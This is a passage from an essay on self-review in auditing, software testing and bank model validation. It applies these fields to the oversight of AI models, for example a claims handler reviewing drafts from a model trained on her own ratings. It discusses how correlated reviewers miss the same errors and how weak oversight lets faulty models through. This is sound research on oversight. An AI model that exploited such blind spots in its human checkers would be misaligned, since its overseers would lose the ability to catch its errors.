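An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they can rely on them. The auditor's firm may also have helped produce those accounts, for example by designing the company's bookkeeping system or valuing its assets. Accountants have detailed rules on this double role, and researchers have published more than a hundred studies of its effects. Nearly all of these studies compare firms, whereas the claims handler is one person checking the results of her own judgement.

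### Self-review and self-interest

ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) code of ethics. Under that code, a self-review threat is the danger that an accountant won't properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, her own or a colleague's, that she now relies on. For example, an accountant might set up a client's financial systems and then report on how well they work.

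A self-interest threat is the danger that money or some other interest will sway an auditor. An auditor who fears losing a client's fees faces this threat even if her firm had nothing to do with the client's accounts. The code also includes the case of an accountant who discovers a significant error in a colleague's past work. She has evaluated the work properly, so the remaining danger is that she will keep quiet about the error.

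At the insurer, the handler's mistaken belief about slow leaks creates a self-review threat, while a wish to protect her reputation creates a self-interest threat. The definition of self-review doesn't depend on motive, so it covers honest blind spots as well as attachment to one's own work.

The code's examples of self-review threats include technology designed using the accountant's or the firm's own expertise or judgement. A model that an audit firm trained on its partners' ratings would fit this description if the firm then relied on the model's output.

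### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and left large debts out of its accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s and advised on some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide its debts.

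Andersen therefore faced both threats. It was auditing arrangements its own staff had advised on, and it could lose about $52 million a year if it fell out with the client. The case doesn't show which threat mattered more, or whether a firm without the extra work would have stopped Enron.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in reaction to several corporate scandals (Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* gives a short history). Congress had little research to guide it. Kizirian and Sargsyan (2016) point out in *The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment* that lawmakers relied on general arguments and a few well-known failures.

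### Bans, rotation and waiting periods

Section 201 of the Act bars audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal auditing, which could leave auditors checking their own firm's figures or systems. The ban also covers management functions, investment services and legal work, where the concern is more that the auditor might side with the client. Firms may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

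The international code relies more on a general test for public interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. An audit firm must refuse a service if the results might affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and the audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's own judgements. According to ACCA's edition, no safeguard can reduce the threat from a firm checking its own work in this way to an acceptable level. For smaller clients, the firm may do routine bookkeeping that needs little judgement if it deals with any serious threat, perhaps by using staff from outside the audit team.

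Two further rules concern individuals. One limits how many years a partner can work on the same client's audit. The other makes the partner who led an audit wait before serving as engagement quality reviewer, the person who goes over the audit team's main judgements and conclusions.

| Rule | International code and standards | United States | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned services | Any service to a public interest entity that might create a self-review threat | A list of services in section 201 | Self-review, though the US list also covers other threats |
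| Partner rotation | Seven years on, then five years off for the lead partner | Lead and reviewing partners may serve five years in a row | Familiarity and self-interest |
| Wait before a former lead partner may review quality | Two years | Must not have led either of the two previous audits | Self-review |

Section 203 of the Act covers rotation (the official text is on GovInfo). The US waiting period comes from *AS 1220*, a standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that the Act created. Some firms qualify for an exemption. The EU also makes companies change audit firms, normally after ten years, although countries can allow longer (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2024, *Measures for enhancing auditor independence*).

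The code's stated reasons for partner rotation are familiarity and self-interest, not self-review. A partner who has spent years with a client may grow too sympathetic to its managers or too anxious to keep its business. If the firm designed the client's bookkeeping system, replacing that partner doesn't prevent self-review, because the new partner still has to judge a colleague's work.

The waiting period addresses a situation much closer to the handler's. A partner who led last year's audit decided which estimates to accept, and many of the same estimates will appear in this year's accounts. As the quality reviewer, that partner would be judging whether their own decisions were sound.

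Under both rules, the audit team loses some knowledge of the client, which the code describes as fundamental to audit quality, so the code includes exceptions. A partner may stay an extra year if, for example, the intended successor falls seriously ill, and a regulator can exempt a firm that has too few qualified people. A lead partner who has rotated off can't advise the team on new issues, but can still discuss the work and conclusions of their final year on the audit. An AI project could use a similar rule to let a former trainer explain old ratings without influencing new verdicts.

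### What the studies of fees found

*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. The studies tested whether fees for non-audit services (anything an audit firm sells besides audits and reviews of accounts) were associated with worse audits. The most common finding was no significant effect on actual quality. However, most studies of outsiders' views found that investors and others trusted an audit less when the auditor had also earned such fees.

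Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it. One is a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive. An auditor who wants to please a client might hold back such a warning. Of the review's 19 studies of these warnings, ten found no significant effect, four found lower quality, and five had results that were positive or depended on the circumstances.

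Three of the best-known studies used different methods. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) looked for signs that managers had manipulated profits, such as earnings that just met analysts' forecasts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

| Study | Sample | Result |
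|---|---|---|
| Frankel and colleagues | US companies' fee disclosures from 2001 | More signs of manipulation where non-audit work made up more of the auditor's fees |
| DeFond and colleagues | Financially distressed US companies in 2000 | No link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions |
| Kinney and colleagues | Confidential US fee data from 1995 to 2000 | No significant link for systems design or internal auditing, fewer restatements with tax services, more with "unspecified" services |

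The worrying result in the top row didn't hold up well. Kizirian and Sargsyan report that later studies got different answers when they measured manipulation in other ways or separated large clients from small ones. Fees for unspecified services remain a concern, but that category mixes different kinds of work, so it is hard to tell what the auditors had done.

We shouldn't read too much into the many null results either, because restatements are rare and that makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Suppose 5% of companies restate their accounts and the double role raises this by a quarter, to 6.25%. A simple comparison would need about 5,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

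Another problem is that these studies measure only the net effect. Designing a client's systems might help a firm notice 10 more errors in every 100, while loyalty to its own design makes it excuse 10 others. A study would find no difference, even though the firm would report more errors with the knowledge but without the loyalty. Quick and colleagues describe separating these two effects as an open question.

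The evidence also has a selection problem. Most of the data come from 2000 or later, when US companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors, and some companies may have bought fewer services from them to avoid criticism. After 2002, US audit firms could no longer sell the banned services to the companies they audited, so later American studies show little about the work that worried Congress most.

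### Separating the money from the self-review

Researchers can isolate the effect of money by looking at services that a client buys from its auditor in later years. The firm can't yet have learned anything from that work and has none of it to review, but the hope of selling it might make the auditor lenient now. Quick and colleagues report that Causholli and colleagues (2014) tried this with US data. Before the Act, but not after it, clients that later bought such services showed more signs of earnings manipulation. The evidence is mixed, because the study found no effect on going-concern opinions or restatements, but self-interest probably caused the harm it did find.

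To isolate self-review, we want studies of services whose results the auditor later has to check, and the review includes a few. Gaver and Paterson (2014) found that insurers' loss reserves, the money set aside for claims, were of lower quality when the auditor had also provided actuarial services. This case is particularly clear because estimating those reserves is one of an actuary's main jobs and checking them is part of the audit.

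Other studies found the opposite. Koh and colleagues (2013) found better earnings quality when auditors had provided IT services. Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found a lower risk of misleading accounts when the external auditor had also done the internal auditing. The results may differ because loss reserves depend heavily on judgement, whereas a computer system can remove errors that any auditor would recognise. These studies don't test that explanation.

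### The firms that designed their clients' systems

Kizirian and Sargsyan came closer to auditors' actual thinking by using the working papers from 78 audits that one office of a large firm did between 1996 and 1999. Each audit was for a different client, and all the clients were high-tech or biotech manufacturers. Forty-one of them had also bought other services from the firm. Some had the firm design or install their financial information systems, while others bought less relevant help, such as advice on negotiations.

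Before testing a client's accounts, auditors judge how likely they are to contain an error. Their judgement determines how hard they look, according to a formula known as the audit risk model:

detection risk = target audit risk / client risk

Client risk is the chance that the accounts contain an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors miss it. Suppose a firm will accept a 5% chance that the accounts contain an error and its auditors miss it. If the auditors put client risk at 50%, they can accept a detection risk of 10%. If they put it at 25%, they can accept a detection risk of 20% and will do fewer tests. But if the true client risk is still 50%, the chance that an error gets through is 50% × 20%, or 10%, twice the target.

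The researchers sorted the auditors' risk ratings for revenue into low and increased. Auditors gave significantly lower risk ratings to clients whose systems their firm had designed, after allowing for size, fees and other differences. Buying unrelated services made no significant difference. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The odds of an increased-risk rating could be anywhere from about 4 to 40,000 times lower, based on the paper's figures.

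The lower ratings may have been justified. A client with a new, professionally designed system should make fewer errors, and auditors whose colleagues had built it would know more about its strengths. If so, the auditors were right to do fewer tests. Kizirian and Sargsyan favour this explanation because a general wish to please clients should also have lowered the ratings of those that bought unrelated services.

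But their argument mainly addresses bias from fees. Bias from self-review would appear exactly where they found the lower ratings, because only those clients were using the firm's own work. The researchers had decided to infer bias only if both kinds of service lowered the ratings, so their test couldn't have detected a bias that affected only the firm's own systems.

They also found that auditors detected fewer errors at these clients, even after allowing for the risk ratings, which they take as a sign that the systems really were better. However, they counted only errors that the same auditors had found. Auditors who trusted the system too much would look less carefully and so would also find fewer errors.

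The same problem would arise at the insurer if the handler rejected fewer drafts from the model she trained. The drafts might be better, or she might be missing more of their faults. To find out, the insurer could have someone else recheck a sample or plant errors in some drafts. The restatement study weakly supports the more favorable interpretation of the audits, since it found no significant link between systems design and later corrections. But the firm's non-audit staff had designed the systems, so the auditors were judging their colleagues' work rather than their own.

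### Experiments on individual auditors

Experiments can examine one person's judgement more directly. In *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, Tan and Jamal (2001) asked each audit manager to assess memos by two seniors, the less senior auditors who worked with them. The firm considered one senior outstanding and the other average. The managers judged the memos first with the writers' names on them and later without.

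Managers the firm rated as average preferred the outstanding seniors' memos when they could see the names but not when the names were hidden, so the preference seems to have come from the names rather than the memos. Managers the firm rated as outstanding didn't show this bias. Since everyone first read the memos with the names showing, some of the change might have come from reading them a second time.

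This fits the idea that hiding which drafts come from "her" model would make the handler fairer. It also suggests that skilled overseers might resist such effects. In Angelovski and colleagues' hiring experiment, by contrast, the managers who were best at the task were the most biased towards the person they had picked. Good judges may discount someone else's reputation but still defend their own choices, although neither experiment tested this. Tan and Jamal's managers hadn't written the memos, so their experiment tested the effect of reputation rather than self-review.

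Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect of reputation. *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* reports that a subordinate's record influenced accountants and other professionals to a similar degree.

In Wilks (2002), *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, auditors judged whether a company was likely to survive. Some learned the partner's opinion before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it later. Those who learned it first saw individual facts as fitting the opinion better and reached conclusions closer to it. This supports having the handler record her own decision before she opens a draft, though the influence in the experiment came from a boss rather than a model.

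A supervisor can also mistake his own influence for a second opinion. Peecher, Piercey and colleagues (2010) note in *The Effects of a Supervisor's Active Intervention in Subordinates' Judgments* that earlier research found that supervisors distort a subordinate's judgement when they step in to coach it. If the supervisor then takes the subordinate's agreement as confirmation, he is partly counting his own opinion twice, as is a handler who takes her model's agreement as confirmation.

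Another person doesn't necessarily solve this. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned whether the original auditor had liked the client's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts. The reviewers' recommendations could differ widely depending on whether they heard that the controller was pleasant or arrogant. A new overseer who reads the handler's notes before the letters might absorb her opinions in the same way.

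Quality reviewers work under similar conditions. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) explains that they talk with the audit team and read its documents. Under *ISQM 2*, the international standard for these reviews, they don't have to gather their own evidence to support the audit opinion. This keeps the review affordable, but an error that never reached the team's files will be hard to spot. In 2023, PCAOB's chair said firms were "increasingly falling short" on these reviews, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023).

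### What carries over to AI oversight

None of this research measures how many errors people miss in their own work compared with a stranger's. The fee studies are particularly far from that comparison because fees don't show whether the same person did the work and checked it. A firm can earn large consulting fees while its consultants and auditors never meet, or a small fee for one valuation that its auditor both made and checked. The null results might even show that using different people within a firm works. An AI company therefore can't cite these results as evidence that trainers make safe overseers, and the existence of strict rules doesn't prove that trainers make unsafe ones.

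The international code's test for banned services is more useful, because it applies to particular pieces of work. For the handler, the test is whether her judgement shaped the letter and whether her check relies on that same judgement. Both are true when the letter refuses a leak claim. But she can check the letter's policy number against the customer's file, so her old ratings hardly matter there. The insurer might let her keep the factual checks and give a colleague the decisions that depend on interpreting the policy.

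A waiting period should start when the insurer stops using a model trained on the handler's ratings, not when she stops rating drafts. If engineers keep training new models on her old ratings, the model she returns to check after two years will still have mistakes that came from her. The time away might weaken her attachment and help her forget individual drafts, but it wouldn't correct her belief about leaks.

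Corrections raise a similar problem. The code makes an exception that lets auditors of public interest entities propose changes to the accounts when they find errors. Without it, they could hardly help a client fix anything. A correction to the accounts usually affects a few entries, but one that engineers use for training can affect thousands of later letters. An insurer that copied the exception would need to record whose corrections went into each new model.

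The strongest finding in the accounting research is that outsiders often trust an audit less when the auditor has sold the client other services. Customers and regulators may also have less trust in an AI system whose trainers approve its work, or whose developer chooses and pays its evaluators. Reassuring them is a legitimate reason to separate the roles, but a company that does so still has to measure whether its new overseers catch more errors.

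## Programmers who test their own code

Software engineering has a rule about individuals as well as firms. In *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook first published in 1979, Glenford Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs. This advice concerns the person who wrote the code, so it is closer to the claims handler's position than most of the accounting rules are. Researchers have since run many experiments on testers, but very few compare a program's author with anyone else.

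### Why Myers gave the advice

A test consists of an input and the output a correct program would give for it. Suppose a programmer at the insurer writes the code that decides which claims need a photograph. The specification requires one for claims over £1,000, but she reads this as £1,000 or more, so her program requires a photograph for a claim of exactly £1,000. When she tests that amount, she expects the program to require one, so it passes.

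Myers gave this kind of repeated misunderstanding as one reason for his rule. The handler made the same kind of mistake about slow leaks. Myers's other reasons were psychological. Someone who has just built a program finds it hard to start trying to break it. Testers also subconsciously want to see the right result, so they may accept a wrong one that looks plausible.

The book's remedy for wishful reading is to write down the exact expected output before running the program. This is the same idea as having the handler record her decision before she opens a draft. Neither method corrects a mistaken expectation, so a programmer who writes "£1,000: photograph needed" in advance is still wrong.

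Marinache's *Testing Principles*, a set of course notes on the book, says that the rule doesn't apply to debugging, which means tracing a known failure to its cause. Knowing the program clearly helps its author debug it. Myers also compared testing to proofreading, which he thought writers shouldn't do for themselves. The University of Auckland's lecture slides *Software Quality* (2015) object that good writers revise their work several times before showing it to anyone. That is a good reason for authors to test their programs first, but not for theirs to be the only test.

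### Degrees of independence

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, treats independence as a matter of degree. Its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), for the entry-level certificate, describes four levels of independence. The last column of the table adds rough equivalents at the insurer.

| Independence | Who tests the work | Equivalent at the insurer |
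|---|---|---|
| None | Its author | The handler who rated the drafts |
| Some | A colleague on the author's team | Another handler on her team |
| High | Someone outside the team but in the same organisation | Someone in the compliance department |
| Very high | Someone from another organisation | An outside firm |

The syllabus argues that independent testers tend to notice different faults because their backgrounds and biases differ from the programmer's, and they can question assumptions in the specification itself. But it says that independence can't replace familiarity with the code, and that developers can find many of their own faults efficiently. For most projects it recommends a mixture of testers. Developers might test the individual parts, a separate team might test the whole system, and people from the business might check whether it does what they need. Safety-critical software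 may need more independence.

ISTQB concedes that separate testers can become isolated from the developers or end up in conflict with them, that managers may blame testers for delays, and that developers may feel less responsible for quality. This last effect could cancel the benefit of separate testing. Suppose a developer working alone leaves 20 faults in a program. A separate tester who catches half of them would reduce that to 10. But if the developer takes less care because someone else will check, and leaves 40 faults, 20 will remain after testing, the same number as without a tester.

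NASA applies the principle on a large scale. Analysts in its Independent Verification and Validation programme, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, check the software for some of the agency's most critical missions. They come from outside the project, and the developers continue their own testing. The number of faults these analysts find doesn't show how much their independence helps, because a second team from inside the project would find some too. A fair evaluation would be to give an inside team the same software, time and budget.

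### Tests that expect the program to work

Even a conscientious tester has to choose what to try. A form that handles ordinary phone numbers correctly might crash when someone types a plus sign, and a tester who enters only ordinary numbers will miss the crash. Choosing tests likely to support what one already believes is a form of confirmation bias.

In two experiments with people of varying expertise, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues found substantial evidence that testers favor tests designed to show that a program works (*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, 1994). *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review of related work, reports that testers run about four such tests for every one that challenges the program.

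*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland with three replications. In Oulu, 43 master's students on a testing course designed tests for MusicFone, an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. They had a written specification and a screenshot, but no program to run.

The researchers called a test consistent if it checked something the specification stated, and inconsistent if it tried something the specification left open. They identified 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, and gave each student a score:

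bias = (consistent tests written / 18) − (inconsistent tests written / 50)

A student who wrote nine consistent tests and five inconsistent ones would score 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. A score of zero would mean she had covered both kinds equally well.

One student wrote no valid tests, and the other 42 all scored above zero. The difference between the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests was large (r = 0.60, where 0.5 counts as large), even though the course had specifically encouraged students to think up inconsistent tests.

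Half the students in Oulu had 30 minutes and half had 60. Those with less time felt much more rushed but didn't show significantly more bias (p = 0.87), though each group had only 21 people. When Salman and colleagues pooled all four experiments, time pressure did increase the bias significantly.

It isn't clear how much expertise helps. Teasley and colleagues found less bias among more expert testers, but their experts were advanced students. Calikli and Bener, who measured bias with reasoning puzzles, found no effect of experience in development or testing. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994) suggests that a complete specification reduces the bias, but its results were inconclusive on whether seeing errors makes people test more sceptically.

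"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. A tester with half an hour should probably start by checking that the app does what the specification promises. The Oulu students also never ran their tests, so we don't know how many faults they would have missed. Still, the preference may lead testers to miss faults. In an industrial experiment by Causevic and colleagues (2013), tests that challenged the program were more likely to be able to detect faults. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review, also cites studies linking confirmation bias in testing to more defects in released software.

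Most of this evidence comes from people who hadn't written the programs they were testing, so it is of little use for judging the effect of authorship. But it suggests that a new tester will often have the same bias. Someone who takes over the handler's approvals might check that each letter has the right name, tone and policy number, but rarely look for reasons the decision itself could be wrong.

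### Authors compared with other people

Myers doesn't seem to have tested his own rule. His study of 59 experienced professionals, *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, compared seven methods of testing one small program. It did not compare programmers testing their own code with outsiders testing it.

*How do students test software units?* (2021) describes an experiment by Edwards that was closer to the right design. Students on a data structures course handed in programs along with their own tests, and Edwards ran everyone's tests on everyone's programs. On average, the tests covered 95.4% of branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision point. But they detected only 13.6% of the bugs. Almost all the students had tested only the "happy path", in which nothing unusual happens. Their marks depended on branch coverage, which may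 explain why their tests covered so many branches but found so few bugs.

About 90% of the tests were the same, so swapping tests with a classmate would probably have helped very little.

Data like these could provide the comparison proposed earlier for Anna and Ben, between checking one's own work and checking someone else's. The result would need careful interpretation, because a student will normally fix any bug her tests reveal before she hands in the program, so the bugs that remain are mostly ones her tests can't detect. A classmate's different tests would therefore find more bugs in her finished program even if the two students were equally good testers.

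This is a good reason for a company to have someone other than the author check a finished program, though it wouldn't show that authors are worse at testing. RLHF has a similar effect when it removes the faults the handler notices and leaves the ones she overlooks.

Psychologists tested the proofreading comparison more directly in experiments published in 1993. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life and later looked for errors such as "student like" for "student life". Twenty minutes after writing, they were worse at finding errors in their own essays than in a stranger's. However, they did better on a stranger's essay if they had already read a correct version of it, so some familiarity helped. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the researchers concluded that the disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity with the text rather than from having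 written it.

This does compare authors with strangers checking the same kind of work, but only part of it applies to the handler. She has never seen the letter on her screen before, so familiarity with its wording can't stop her from reading it properly. A writer also recognises "student like" as a mistake once she notices it. Two weeks away from the photograph program might help its author spot a typing error, but she would still think £1,000 was over the limit.

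### Reviewers who miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a program. Out of 100 faults, the first misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of those, so 4 faults get past both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 12 faults get past both.

The second reviewer is no less skilled in the latter case. She still misses 20 faults in total, made up of 12 that the first reviewer missed and 8 of the 80 that the first reviewer caught. The correlation between their misses is

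(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

This is close to the 0.51 estimated earlier for two programmers' verdicts on the same AI-written program, after allowing for the truth.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind removes faults slowly. If a third and a fourth reviewer each miss 60% of what is left, the remaining faults fall from 12 to about 7 and then to about 4. So it takes four of these reviewers to find as many faults as two independent ones. It could take more, because the faults that several reviewers miss are probably the hardest to see. A careless second reviewer whose misses were independent would find more faults than the skilled one if she missed fewer than 60% of them.

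Programs that different people wrote from the same specification show how large such overlaps can be in practice. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. The question matters for testers too, because a tester who works out the correct outputs herself is in effect producing another version.

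Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

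The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same tests. From the paper's figures, we would expect only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Working at different universities didn't prevent this. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. The table shows how well five of the Irvine programs would have served as a check on it.

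| Irvine program | Its failures in a million tests | Version 8's failures that it shared |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 (100%) |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 (34%) |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 (11%) |
| Version 12 | 427 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 |

Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment and failed about ten times as often as version 20, but it would have been a much better check on version 8. It was right in 89% of the cases that version 8 got wrong, while version 20 was wrong in all of them. A company that chose its second reviewer by overall accuracy alone could likewise end up with one who misses the same errors as the first.

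These figures somewhat overstate how many errors would go unnoticed. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different results. Comparing those results would still reveal a problem.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove the faults peculiar to one person and leave the common misunderstandings.

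Pride doesn't seem to explain these faults. Of the 27 programmers, 21 estimated how reliable their programs were, and most of those programs were more reliable than estimated.

A second program would still have caught many errors. About four in five of the individual failures happened on tests that every other program got right, although version 22 alone accounted for about half of all the failures. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

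The experiment was limited because it covered one problem, the longest program had only 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of these critics described the experiment inaccurately.

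Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare, as in life-critical software. The insurer can test for independence more easily because its errors are more common. If specialists identified 100 wrong letters and two handlers who each miss 20% reviewed them, both would be expected to miss the same 4 or so if their misses were independent. If they missed the same 12, the insurer would have good reason to look for a different second reviewer.

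### Reviewing code written with an AI assistant

Many programmers now tell an AI model what they want and review the code it writes. They are trainers only in a loose sense, because their instructions shape a single piece of work rather than the model itself. But the old problem can still arise. A programmer who misreads the £1,000 rule will put her misreading into the instructions, and when the model follows them correctly, the code will look right to her. She may also know the code less well than if she had written it, and so lose some of the author's usual advantage.

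*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses 978 posts, reports wide support among developers for taking full responsibility for the AI-written code they submit, on the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code". Some developers want people to review their own submissions before a colleague sees them, and others suggest a second review by an outside team.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines accounts by four experienced users of coding agents. All four say that humans remain responsible for the result. One still reviews every line, but another programmer quoted in the paper no longer reads most of the code. These accounts describe what programmers do or believe they should do, but don't show how many faults anyone catches.

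Using AI to check code doesn't guarantee a fresh point of view. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* gives preliminary evidence that ChatGPT also favours tests that fit the specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment again with multiple versions of the same program, but those versions may share errors too.

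The experiment proposed for Anna and Ben would be fairly easy to adapt to code. Each would write instructions for the same task, and both would review the programs a model produced from the two sets. Unlike claims letters, the programs could go through a large set of official tests, so the researchers wouldn't need specialists to decide which were wrong. The researchers would have to write those tests from a specification that neither programmer had interpreted for them.

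## Bank rules that separate model builders from model validators

A mistake in a bank's lending model can take years to appear, whereas a mistake in a program often shows up the first time someone runs the right test. In the meantime, the bank may seem to be making money.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a small business will fail to repay a $10,000 loan. The bank earns $600 if the business repays and loses $6,000 if it doesn't, so it should lend when the chance of default is below about 9%. The model estimates a 6% chance for cafes, which implies an average profit of $204 per loan. If the true figure is 12%, the bank loses an average of $192 per loan. On 10,000 loans, an expected profit of about $2 million becomes a loss of about $1.9 million. But most of the cafes will keep up their payments for the first year, so the lending team will look successful.

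The model's developer may have estimated the default rate from years when the economy was doing well. If she then checks the model against similar years, it will pass.

### Effective challenge

For 15 years, the main US guidance on this problem was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators wanted objective, well-informed people to look for a model's limitations and get it changed where necessary, a process they called "effective challenge".

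Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. Influence requires the authority to challenge developers and the support of managers who will make sure someone acts on the findings. OpenAI's testers lacked that influence in April 2025, when the company released a GPT-4o update they disliked.

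An invented example shows why separation alone may not help. An independent validator finds 70% of a model's faults and reports 95% of those, but the bank acts on only half of her reports, so it fixes about 33% of the faults. The developer finds only 50% of the faults and admits to 70% of those, but she fixes all the ones she admits to, or 35% of the total. The bank would therefore do slightly better relying on the developer. If it acted on 90% of the validator's reports, it would fix about 60% of the faults.

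The regulators said that validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it is found valid. But they wrote that independence is "not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines may support independence, but the regulators wanted banks to judge it by what validators do and the results of their work. One sign that validators have influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of validation.

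Regulators were wary of relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. A lending team, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many loans to cafes.

The 2011 definition of a model covered methods based on expert judgement if the output was a number. A reward model trained on the claims handler's ratings would fit, but the letters would not. The regulators still wanted banks to have rigorous controls for methods with non-numerical output.

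### One model from development to revalidation

The table follows the small-business model through the 2011 process.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The bank's modellers, with advice from the lending team | Design, test and document the model |
| Validation before use | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Some of the tests, if an independent party reviews them critically and does more |
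| Approval | Whoever the bank's policy names, while the lending team makes sure it happens and risk-control staff can restrict use | Explain the model and supply evidence |
| Monitoring | Whoever the bank's policy names, with independent review | Some of the checks, on the same condition as before |
| Revalidation | Independent reviewers, after any material change | Make the changes and test them |
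| Internal audit | Auditors who did none of the validation themselves | Answer questions |

Validation has three parts. The first is to examine the model's design, including whether its data represent the borrowers it will score. For example, a validator might notice that the data include no recession. The second is to monitor the model in use, partly by comparing its results with those of other models. The third is to compare its predictions with what happened.

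The developer can usefully do some of this testing. She already has the code and knows which inputs are delicate, so she could change each input slightly and see whether the scores jump. The validator might then repeat a few of these tests and add some that the developer didn't choose. This arrangement uses much of the developer's knowledge, but it works only if the validator does more than read her report.

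Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with real outcomes from a period that the developer didn't use to build it. If the model gave each of 2,000 cafes a 6% chance of default, about 120 should default. If 240 do, the model is wrong, regardless of whether the developer or someone else counts the defaults. Because loans take time to fail, the regulators also recommended early warning measures, which could include counting missed payments in the first few months.

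Banks were also supposed to study overrides, the cases where an employee rejects the model's answer. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, suggests that the model needs work. A low rate is less reliable evidence that the model works well. At the insurer, the handler would rarely override a refusal of a leak claim, because she makes the same mistake as the model.

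The regulators asked banks to review each model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm the earlier validation. If significant problems came up before a model's first use, the bank was supposed to forbid its use or tightly restrict it until someone fixed them. The rules also separate auditing from validation, so an auditor who helped validate a model shouldn't then judge the bank's system for managing models.

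### JPMorgan's new risk model

Nine months after the regulators issued this guidance, JPMorgan Chase introduced a faulty model that had passed a separate review. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position eventually lost more than $6.2 billion, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. (The "whale" was a trader in London whose bets were large enough to move the market.)

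The office measured its risk with a version of value at risk (VaR) defined as the loss that the portfolio should stay within on 95 trading days out of 100. The bank set a limit on the office's VaR. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* reports that the office exceeded its limit four days in a row in January 2012 and switched to a new model on 30 January. Its VaR immediately appeared to fall by half.

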